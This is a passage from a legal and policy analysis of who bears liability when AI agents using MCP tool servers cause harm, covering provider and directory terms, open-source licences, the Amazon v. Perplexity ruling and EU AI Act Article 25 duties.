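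The May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement with business customers is similar to Anthropic's terms but differs in three ways that matter for agents. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, which Anthropic's terms don't do. Like Anthropic, it capped liability at twelve months' payments, but the cap did not protect a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The customer also had to cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to any application the customer had built on the service.

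That last clause could be expensive for a host maker. If another company's coding assistant, built on OpenAI's model, deleted the repository and the hotel sued OpenAI, that company would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, without a cap, and apparently even if the model had made the mistake. Anthropic's terms are narrower, requiring customers to cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that Anthropic prohibits.

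OpenAI has since replaced that agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, dates the newer version to 1 January 2026. Its summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) still gives a cap of twelve months' fees.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases. Users decide what access and authority to give an agent, and must supervise it in a way that fits the task and its possible consequences. They should take any purchase errors to the bank or payment provider. Users also connect ChatGPT to outside services through apps at their own risk.

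Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends that customers do much of the same work. Like the NSA, Google warns that a trusted server can gain new tools without approval, and it tells customers to review the tool list periodically and restrict what agents may change. Customers must also turn on and configure data recovery themselves. A court might treat a customer who ignored this guidance as careless, though the guidance doesn't create liability on its own.

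There is a good argument for making the customer responsible, since the deploying organisation chooses the tools and grants the access, and the model provider may not know what a tool is connected to. A company that charges a few dollars for a task also can't promise to pay for every loss the task might cause. But these terms make the customer responsible whether it granted permissions carelessly or the model confused two names. In the second case, only the model provider can improve the model, and the cap removes most of the financial pressure that a customer's claim might have put on it to do so.

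### What server authors promise in order to be listed

Claude and ChatGPT each have a directory where users can find tools. A server author who wants a listing has to accept the directory's terms, which create a contract between the author and the model provider where there would otherwise be none. The author makes nearly all of the promises in it.

Anthropic requires the author to indemnify it against claims, damages or liabilities related to the software "or users' interactions with it". The terms don't cap this indemnity or limit it to cases where the author was at fault. The indemnity could arguably cover the 140 wrongly closed accounts, even though the billing server worked as its author intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ*, the terms apply as written, with rare exceptions for strategic partners, so most authors can't negotiate a better deal.

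OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (17 December 2025) also require the author to indemnify OpenAI, and they limit OpenAI's liability to $100. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for the content of the requests it sends, so an author whose server carries out a mistaken call has no promise from OpenAI to rely on.

The same terms cover custom connectors that a user creates in ChatGPT's developer mode. So a firm that connects a volunteer's server this way seems to make a developer's promises to OpenAI about software it didn't write and may not have read.

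The directories also require authors to deal with problems in their tools. Anthropic requires authors to maintain their software and address problems within a reasonable time, and its directory terms require them to accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with reasonable care. OpenAI requires authors to report vulnerabilities and breaches to it promptly. Either company can remove a tool that doesn't meet its requirements. For a business that depends on the listing, the threat of removal is probably a stronger incentive than the threat of a lawsuit, and a tool can be removed before anyone has been harmed.

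Some of Anthropic's rules require more than MCP does. Authors must attach the annotations that MCP leaves optional, including those that mark tools as read-only or destructive. Descriptions must match what a tool does and must not create confusion or conflict with other software in the directory. This last rule could apply to two servers that use "inactive" differently, if somebody noticed, but only Anthropic can enforce it. The deploying organisation isn't a party to the directory terms, and Anthropic doesn't promise its customers that authors will comply.

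#### What a listing tells the user

Anthropic tests the tools of connectors it labels "Verified", but warns that the label isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. It screens "Community" connectors without reviewing them in depth. Users can also add custom connectors that Anthropic has not reviewed.

OpenAI checks for later changes more systematically. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires an author to supply five test cases in which the tool should act and three in which it should not. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. New tools stay unavailable until they are approved, and if a scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description. These checks would hinder the description switch in the demonstration the NSA cited, but would be less likely to catch the extra line in postmark-mcp's code.

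OpenAI's terms for users still describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI". Both companies also reserve the right to review software without accepting an obligation to monitor it. They have a legal reason to be careful, because a victim could argue that a company that tests the tools in its directory took on the task of checking them and did it badly. Such a company is more like the blood banks' association in *Snyder*, which inspected its members, than MCP's steward is.

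### The official registry and open-source licences

The official MCP registry does much less checking. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 2 September, cover both publishers of entries and users of the data. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the entries as self-reported and leaves serving end users to the marketplaces inside host applications.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The policy explicitly excludes security vulnerabilities as grounds for removal, so that the registry stays open and other catalogues do the filtering. A malicious package like postmark-mcp would therefore qualify for removal, but a legitimate server with a bug like Asana's would not. This rule is defensible for a central index, but an employee who finds a server in the official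 registry may assume that somebody has checked it.

Many authors publish their code under the MIT licence or the Apache License 2.0. The MIT licence supplies the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability in contract and tort. The Apache licence has similar exclusions, but allows for cases where the law may override them, such as gross negligence by an author. It also makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them. A distributor may offer its own warranty, often for a fee, but can't commit the original authors to it.

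These terms are a reasonable exchange for free code, since few volunteers would publish a tool if one user's loss could bankrupt them. In most legal systems, the terms don't protect a developer who steals deliberately, so postmark-mcp's developer could hardly rely on them. They may also not apply to a firm that only sends requests to a volunteer's remote server, because an open-source licence mainly gives permission to copy, change and share code, and the firm does none of these. Unless the volunteer publishes separate terms, the two may have no agreement.

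The table sets out the main promises.

| Who promises | To whom | What | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Business customer | To cover intellectual property claims; for most other losses, to pay up to 12 months' fees | Undated |
| Business customer | Anthropic | To evaluate outputs, answer for its account, and cover claims about its data or prohibited uses | Undated |
| OpenAI | Business customer | To match its documentation and cover intellectual property claims; for most other losses, to pay up to 12 months' payments | May 2025, since replaced |
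| Business customer | OpenAI | To cover claims about its applications, its content and its breaches of the agreement | May 2025, since replaced |
| User of an agent | OpenAI | To supervise the agent and answer for its actions and purchases | 13 November 2026 |
| Server author | Anthropic | To cover claims related to the server and investigate reported flaws | Undated |
| Server author | OpenAI | To cover third-party claims related to the server and report flaws | 17 December 2025 |
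| OpenAI | Server author | To pay no more than $100 | 17 December 2025 |
| Open-source author | Anyone who uses the code | Permission to use it, with no warranty | MIT; Apache 2.0 (2004) |

### Can a service refuse to deal with agents?

An agent may also use a service whose owner doesn't want it there. The service's terms may forbid automated access, and the user is usually the one who accepted those terms. Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI search company, tested whether Amazon could act against the agent's maker instead.

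Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic as coming from the assistant, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

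Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself and in violation of Amazon's terms of service. But Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

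The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court took to mean a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling was still in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

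The court viewed the user as the one who acts, which is close to the position that model providers take in their terms. But the ruling does not settle who is liable for an agent in general. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims". The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

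That footnote may expose the users to claims from Amazon. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the question in a comment published with McCarthy's article. An earlier case shows that a claim based on terms of service can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. LinkedIn tried to stop the company hiQ from collecting public profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not unauthorised access. Ropes & Gray notes that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

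The result under the CFAA could also differ for an agent that uses MCP. If a host application runs in its maker's data centre, the maker's computers may contact the tool server. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent which communicates directly with another company's servers might not benefit from the ruling.

A service that publishes its own MCP server has invited agents to use it, so a dispute over access is less likely. Disputes are more likely with an unofficial server, which an outsider has written to control somebody else's service. A firm that installs one may break that service's terms without realising it. Anthropic reduces this risk in its directory by generally requiring authors to own or control the web addresses their software connects to, but the directory's rules don't stop users from adding an unofficial server as a custom connector.

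### What contracts cannot do

The hotel accepted none of the terms between the other parties. Anthropic's liability cap therefore doesn't limit what the hotel could claim from Anthropic, and an open-source disclaimer doesn't settle whether the server's author owed the hotel a duty of care. The hotel may still lose in an American court under the general law because its loss is purely financial. If the hotel has a contract with the company that runs the booking service, that contract may also cap what the hotel can claim from that company.

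An injured outsider can thus have a larger legal claim than a paying customer. In the earlier example of the changed drug dose, a hospital that bought the model directly from its provider could recover only a limited amount from that provider for its own losses, while no contract would limit the patient's claim.

Contracts have more influence after the victim is paid. If the host maker compensates the hotel, it might ask the model provider to contribute, but the cap could limit that claim to a year's fees. It might instead pursue the server author, with whom it may have no contract. The loss tends to stay with a party that the victim can find and that has no useful contract for passing it on. This will often be the deploying organisation, because the victim knows its name.

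An indemnity is also worth only as much as the person who gave it can pay. A volunteer who lists a server may promise to cover unlimited claims against a wealthy AI company, but could pay very little of what a large accident would cost.

Private agreements can't remove duties that the law makes compulsory. The EU's AI Act calls for written agreements between some of the companies in the chain, and EU product liability law prevents a manufacturer from contracting out of its liability to an injured person. Anthropic and OpenAI apply the exclusions in their terms only as far as the law permits.

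The directory terms also do little to preserve evidence. They don't require a server author to log each call or to share a log with the deploying organisation after a failure. Anthropic forbids servers in its directory from collecting unnecessary conversation data for logging. Both companies also send most contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so courts will have few chances to explain publicly how these clauses apply to agents.

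### Could a tool protocol carry rules on loss?

Payment cards are a useful comparison because their common technical standard came with rules on who would bear a loss. Before October 2015, the bank that had issued the genuine card usually bore the loss when a counterfeit was used in an American shop. Chip cards were much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but banks had to issue them and shops had to buy terminals that could read them, and neither investment was worth much without the other.

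On 1 October 2015 the main US card networks shifted liability for this kind of fraud to the side that had not adopted the chip. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop's bank became liable and could pass the loss on to the shop. If both sides had adopted the chip, the issuing bank generally remained liable. The change didn't cover online purchases, and petrol stations had longer to replace their pumps.

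This rule avoided arguments over who had been careless, because each side had one well-defined precaution to take and the transaction record showed whether it had taken it. The networks put the rule in their own rulebooks rather than in the technical standard for chips. Those rulebooks bound the networks' member banks, which had contracts with the shops.

Newer protocols for agent payments deal mostly with authorisation and evidence. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google released in September 2025, the user signs digital records called mandates. One type states what the agent may buy and under what conditions, while another records the exact goods and price. If the user disputes a purchase, the parties can compare it with what the user signed. AP2 leaves the question of who pays to the payment networks' rules and the law.

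The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the same month, lets an agent give a merchant a payment token that works only with that merchant and only up to a set amount. The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds and disputed charges. OpenAI's related *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI and cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000.

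A signed mandate would help a user whose agent bought two plane tickets when the user had authorised only one. It would help less if the user had signed a vague instruction to find "a good deal" and then disliked the result.

MCP could carry similar evidence, such as a signed record that a named person approved the deletion of a named repository. But it couldn't make anyone pay based on that record, because developers can use the protocol without joining an organisation or accepting a rulebook. The directory operators are better placed to require payment, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have terms with both server authors and customers, much as a card network connects the banks of shops and cardholders.

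A directory could, for example, make the server author bear the loss from an unconfirmed deletion if the author had not labeled the tool as destructive. If the author had labeled it and the host application didn't ask for confirmation, the host maker would bear the loss. Suitable records could show whether the tool was labeled and whether the host asked for confirmation, and both precautions would be easy to take.

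One obstacle is that the company writing this rule would often be the host maker and so would be setting its own liability, whereas Visa and Mastercard don't issue cards or run shops. Losses are also harder to limit. A fraudulent card payment costs roughly the amount charged, but deleting a repository might do no harm or might stop a business for a week, so the rule would probably need a cap or insurance. No label or confirmation prompt would have exposed the mix-up over "inactive", so a rule like the one for chip cards would suit deletions and payments much better than misunderstandings between tools.

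## Which duties does the EU AI Act give to each party?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act are compulsory, unlike contract terms, and public authorities enforce them. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, so an American firm that sells an agent in France has the same duties as a French one.

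*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the latest amendment to the 2024 Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It rewrote parts of Article 25, which divides duties among companies that contribute to the same AI system. It also postponed that Article and most other rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

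### The roles in the Act

The Act mainly distinguishes between two roles for AI systems. The AI Act provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, usually the deploying organisation, uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or Gemini, have separate duties for the model. One company can hold all of these roles.

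The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act treats an agent as an AI system, and that the duties that apply depend on what the agent is for, not how it works. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one with the same design that writes code or manages email mainly has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The 2026 amendment includes the term "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but doesn't define the term.

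Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Most of the Act would therefore probably not apply to the coding assistant that deleted the repository or the agent that closed 140 accounts, however much money the victims lost. The firms using them would still have to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but since July they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

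Suppose a recruitment company sells a hospital an agent that ranks job applicants. The agent runs on another company's model and uses outside tool servers to read CVs, book interviews and search the web.

| Party | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it |
| Recruitment company | AI Act provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system complies before selling it |
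| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Server author | Supplier of a tool, service or component | Agree in writing to help the recruitment company comply, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Protocol steward | None | None for publishing the specification |
| Job applicant | Affected person | None, but may complain to a regulator |

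### Is a tool server an AI system?

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A server that adds an interview to a calendar carries out fixed instructions, so it doesn't infer in this sense. It is a tool, a service or a component, and Article 25 treats suppliers of all three alike.

If the CV server uses its own model to score applicants, it does infer, and its author is selling it for use in hiring. The server could then be a high-risk AI system in its own right, and its author would be an AI Act provider with the full set of duties. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about agents that delegate work to other agents. A main agent with three specialist agents under it could be one AI system or four, depending partly on whether a company places the specialists on the market separately. A server that anyone can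 install from a registry looks more like a separate product than an internal part.

MCP doesn't help the recruitment company tell the difference, because the protocol doesn't require the author to disclose that a model produces the answer.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that the companies behind run-time tools fall "almost entirely outside" the Act's categories. That fairly describes an ordinary calendar server, whose author has at most the one duty in the table, but it is less accurate for the CV server, whose author may have many duties without knowing it.

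### How another company becomes the AI Act provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if, after the first sale, it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital offered the ranking agent to other hospitals under its own brand, it would become the provider under the AI Act, although its contract with the recruitment company could allocate the duties differently. The Article does not include this option for modifications or changes of purpose.

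A firm can most easily become a provider by accident when it changes what a system is used for. Suppose a firm with twelve employees uses a general office assistant, which is not high-risk. A manager then connects it to the recruitment inbox and asks it to rank the candidates. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) thinks that putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would likely count as such a change. The firm would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of the assistant, duties much better suited to a software manufacturer.

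When AI serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the manufacturer is the AI's provider under the Act if it sells the AI with the product under its own name. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety part to exclude software that only offers convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

#### What the first provider still owes

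When one company replaces another as the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, the first company is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. The original Act described this help only in general terms. The amended Act specifies that it includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and, where relevant, access for testing.

This is an improvement for agents. If the maker of the office assistant knows that it often picks the wrong tool when two have similar names, the twelve-person firm would be entitled to hear about it. The firm probably makes too few calls to discover the pattern itself.

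The maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. The firm would then have all the duties of an AI Act provider and no right to the maker's help. Nannini and colleagues argue that if a platform makes high-risk uses technically trivial, a company wanting to keep it out of the high-risk category should block those uses in the software as well as prohibit them in a general statement. Article 25 itself requires only a clear statement.

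This exception is also oddly drafted, because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. On a literal reading, a first provider that prohibits high-risk use might remain the provider under the AI Act when a customer ignores the prohibition. Lawmakers probably did not intend that result, since the rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation.

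### The written agreement with suppliers

The fourth paragraph of Article 25 matters most for tool servers. It requires an AI Act provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process that the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added models to the list by name, so they are covered whether or not they count as components.

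Both sides have this duty, so a server author could not keep supplying the recruitment company while refusing to discuss terms. But the agreement only has to cover help with compliance, so it need not include a warranty, an indemnity or any other promise about who pays for a failure.

Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share for each of the rules for high-risk systems. For risk management, a tool's author could describe its intended purpose, the risks found in testing and any measures taken against them. For accuracy and security, the author could add the conditions that make the tool perform badly, its known vulnerabilities and any patches. The paper also separates information that a supplier should send unprompted, such as notice of an update, from information that the AI Act provider should request, such as details needed after an incident.

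Such an agreement could require the change notices and logs that MCP leaves optional. Under the Act, the recruitment company must keep its system's logs only to the extent that it controls them, and it normally has no access to logs on someone else's server. A written agreement could give it access.

Schnurr reads the Act as requiring a supplier to answer only requests that are necessary for a particular duty under it, so the supplier can decline broad or speculative ones. Schnurr also suggests that a supplier should have to provide more information the more its tool affects the system's risks. By that measure, the CV server's author would have to provide a lot of information, and the calendar server's author very little.

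#### The open-source exemption

Someone who makes a tool, service, process or component available to the public under a free and open-source licence doesn't need the agreement. A volunteer who publishes a tool server under the MIT licence therefore doesn't have to negotiate with every company that downloads it. The official MCP development kits are open-source, so their maintainers would ordinarily be exempt too.

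The exemption protects volunteers, but the recruitment company still has to show that its whole system complies, including a component whose author has no obligations to it. The company can inspect the open code, which partly makes up for having no agreement with the author.

The position is less clear for a remote server, since the recruitment company may be using only the service, not the licensed code. Schnurr similarly notes that web services are often free to use but seldom open-source, so they don't obviously qualify.

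The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those that anyone can download. The supplier of such a model seems to need an agreement with every AI Act provider that builds a high-risk system on it, though the supplier may not know who those providers are.

#### Penalties, and whom they reach

Before July, the Act's list of breaches that could lead to a substantial fine did not include Article 25. The amendment added the duties to cooperate and to make a written agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, somewhat larger ones, it is whichever is lower. A recruitment company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000.

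But the new entry in the Official Journal of the European Union covers "obligations of providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The author of a simple calendar server is none of these. On that reading, the author and the recruitment company must make an agreement, but only the company risks a fine if they don't. A court might read the words more broadly, since lawmakers presumably wanted the penalty to apply to both sides. Otherwise, the company's main way to persuade an unwilling author would be to stop using the tool.

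### Does a new tool server change the system?

The hospital can connect another tool server in minutes. Whether this makes it the provider under the AI Act depends on the definition of a substantial modification. A change is substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

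Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to agents. They argue that choosing a tool from a documented and tested list is normal behaviour because the provider planned for it. Behaviour is much harder to classify when an agent finds new ways to combine tools or extends its work beyond the documented uses. The table applies this reasoning to particular connections.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
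| The hospital turns on a calendar server that the recruitment company tested and documented | No substantial modification |
| The hospital replaces it with a similar server that nobody tested | Probably none, if the server can't affect the ranking or the system's security |
| The hospital connects a server that supplies applicants' social media posts, and the agent uses them in its ranking | Probably a substantial modification, which makes the hospital the AI Act provider |
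| A firm connects a general office assistant to its recruitment inbox and uses it to rank candidates | A change of purpose, which makes the firm the AI Act provider |
| The author of the CV server changes how it summarises work experience | Unclear |

What the servers add matters more than how many there are. A single connection to applicants' social media could introduce a new source of bias into every ranking, while ten more calendar servers might change nothing that the Act regulates.

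The CV server is the hardest case in the table because neither the hospital nor the recruitment company has done anything. Article 25 applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, it could make the server author the AI Act provider of a hospital recruitment system the author has never heard of. It seems more reasonable to say that the author changed a tool, not the system. The recruitment company would then still be responsible for noticing the difference, because it must monitor the agent after sale, but it could do so only if it learned of the update or compared rankings from before and after.

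The recruitment company can reduce the uncertainty by planning for new tools. It could state in its assessment that customers may connect any calendar server that meets certain conditions, and test the agent with several of them. It can still only test types of behaviour, because it can't test every combination of tools.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on sale in the EU if its behaviour changes in ways its makers can't trace, because they cannot show that it still matches the system they assessed. They wrote this in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply that August. The rules have since been postponed, so the conclusion is premature, but the argument should hold once they apply.

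### Tools that join at run time

A written agreement takes time, but an agent can connect to a new tool halfway through a task. It may find the tool's server in a registry of thousands and use it only once. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 25 assumes a contract that can't exist in these circumstances. The recruitment company's assessment covers only the tools in use when it was made, and the agent may since have switched to others. Under the Act, the company is expected to monitor how its system interacts with other AI systems after sale, but is given no power to make a newly found supplier cooperate.

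Schnurr agrees that a written agreement "appears infeasible" for a relationship that begins only at run time. The recruitment company can't negotiate with a supplier it has not identified, and a search provider can't know that its answer to a query will affect a job application.

#### Direct and chain-based information

The paper compares two ways for information to reach the AI Act provider. In the direct arrangement, the AI Act provider makes a separate agreement with each supplier. In the chain-based arrangement, each company deals only with its immediate suppliers and passes on what it learns from them.

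Suppose the recruitment company builds its agent on a ready-made agent platform. The platform uses one model and 12 tool servers, and each server relies on two other services. Under the direct arrangement, the recruitment company would need 38 agreements, 24 of them with services it may never have heard of. In the chain, it makes one agreement, with the platform. The platform makes 13, and each server author makes two. The total is still 38, but each agreement is between companies that already deal with each other.

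Article 25 mentions only agreements between the AI Act provider and its suppliers, which favours the direct arrangement. Schnurr nevertheless prefers the chain. One of the Act's introductory notes refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which might limit the duty to things the provider deliberately built in. The chain would also use each company's knowledge of its own suppliers. But Schnurr concedes that the Article mostly doesn't address the earlier links, so the platform's right to information from its server authors would depend on its contracts with them.

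That is a serious weakness for MCP. Information passes along the chain only if each party has a business relationship with the next, so it would usually stop between the host maker and the author of a server that a user installs.

#### Should only direct suppliers have a duty?

Schnurr proposes that a supplier should have duties under this part of Article 25 only if it has a direct contract with the AI Act provider for the high-risk system. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use, for example by advertising its tool for hiring.

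The argument for this limit is proportionality. Without it, the developer of a weather or search tool might need to prepare for questions from recruitment companies, banks and hospitals, even though the tool has no particular connection to any of them. Rules meant for a few sensitive uses would spread across ordinary digital services. Faced with this uncertainty, suppliers might also refuse to serve high-risk systems, which could keep useful tools out of medicine.

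The objection is that this leaves a gap where the Act would be most useful. Suppose a search server starts returning outdated professional registrations, so the ranking agent rejects qualified nurses. The server's author may know about the fault, but without a direct contract would have no duty under Article 25 to tell the recruitment company. The recruitment company would be responsible to the regulator for a fault it could not see. Suppliers would also have a reason to avoid contracts about high-risk systems. An author's agreement with a tool directory would not fill the gap, because a different company usually runs the directory and the agreement doesn't concern the hospital's system.

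Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. The paper states that its views are the author's own and that these companies bear no responsibility for its contents. But large suppliers of digital services would benefit from the limit it proposes, so readers should judge the proposal on its reasoning. Schnurr also acknowledges that unequal bargaining power can prevent fair agreements, and that voluntary cooperation may collapse after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most. Both problems strengthen the case for some duty that doesn't depend on a contract.

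A simpler answer for high-risk agents is not to let them find their own tools. The recruitment company could restrict the agent to servers whose authors have signed an agreement and open-source servers it has inspected. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions in software outside the model, and a list of approved servers could be enforced the same way. The agreement then looks inconvenient rather than impossible. The agent would lose some flexibility, but a system that ranks job applicants has little need to discover strangers' tools mid-task.

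This would not suit a web search, where the useful information may be on any of millions of pages. The recruitment company could make an agreement with the search service but not with every site in the results. For those sites, it would have to rely on its own checks or limit what the agent may do with what it reads.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's design, which is based on the assumptions that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role. They doubt that disclosure duties can solve the many-hands problem. Schnurr is more optimistic that contracts and official guidance can make the existing rules work. Schnurr's approach seems sufficient when an agent is limited to a closed list of tools. But if the agent can add any server it finds, Gardhouse and colleagues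 have the better argument, because guidance can't create a relationship between companies that don't know of each other.

### What model providers owe to builders

Article 53 of the Act gives model providers duties that apply even when the model isn't put to a high-risk use. They must document the model for the authorities and give companies that build AI systems on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. These duties began in August 2025, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendment did not suspend them. A host maker building an ordinary coding assistant can therefore already rely on Article 53.

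The recruitment company has to take the documentation into account in its own risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues add that its duty to manage risk covers more than the model provider chooses to disclose. If the documentation doesn't mention how often the model confuses similar applicants, the company still has to test for it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard form for this information. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for the written agreement under Article 25, but notes that a high-risk system may need more information, since the form is the same for every model, whatever its use.

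Article 53 gives server authors no right to information about a model. That right belongs to companies that build the model into an AI system, which a calendar server's author doesn't do. But the information could help server authors write better tool descriptions. For example, an author who knew that a certain model tended to overlook warnings at the end of a long description could put them at the beginning.

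Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a host maker may also become a model provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally. Few host makers are likely to do this just to improve an agent's use of tools. The EU's AI Office has confirmed that a model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing the model against attacks.

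### When the duties start, and the missing guidance

The Official Journal of the European Union gives fixed dates for the high-risk rules, including Article 25.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules apply to systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

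Systems already on the market get more favourable treatment. If the recruitment company first sells its agent in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling the same version to new customers. If adding a tool server changes the design enough, it could bring an exempt agent under the rules for the first time. That gives the company a reason to keep an old agent unchanged, even if a newer version would be safer. If the hospital is a public authority, the exemption ends in 2030 at the latest.

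The delay happened because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There is also little guidance on tool servers. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, but the Act sets no deadline for them. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms for AI Act providers and their suppliers. In June 2026, Schnurr was still recommending what the guidelines and contract terms should contain, and reported that companies were already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules.

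Model terms would be especially useful to small server authors, who can't pay a lawyer to write a different agreement for each customer. An author could publish general facts about a tool once for all users, and use a short standard agreement to cover logs, vulnerabilities and incidents. This would not cover a server that an agent finds on its own, unless the agreement could take effect as soon as the agent connected.

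Guidance on agents has been slow too. Nannini and colleagues found in April that the AI Office had published none specifically on agents and described its views as "only preliminary". The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and released a draft in May. Until the guidelines are final, a company whose general-purpose agent might be used in recruitment has to judge for itself whether the agent is high-risk and record its reasons.

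### Who enforces the duties, and for whom

Which regulator enforces the Act depends on whether the same company built the agent and its model. If a company sells an agent that runs on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against it, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. If the recruitment company builds the same agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model. In both cases, a national authority also supervises the hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split may delay action against a failing agent.

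The amendment gave the AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to the system and order the company to keep relevant data. It can also fine a company that does not comply up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. An order to keep data could preserve the conversation and tool descriptions that an investigator needs. But these powers, like the new fines, are directed at operators, so they may not reach an independent server author. The AI Office also has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request, and by then the author of a remote server may have replaced the faulty version several times.

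Fines imposed by the AI Office go into the EU's general budget, not to the person harmed. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected can complain to the authority, which may order the recruitment company to correct the system. But the Act gives the applicant no right to damages from the company, the hospital or the server author. Anyone seeking compensation must claim under other law, where a breach of the Act may be evidence.

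## When does EU liability law make a tool maker pay?

Product liability is often the most promising of these other laws for someone harmed by an agent, because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It names software as a product, which settles a long dispute about whether the old rules applied to software.

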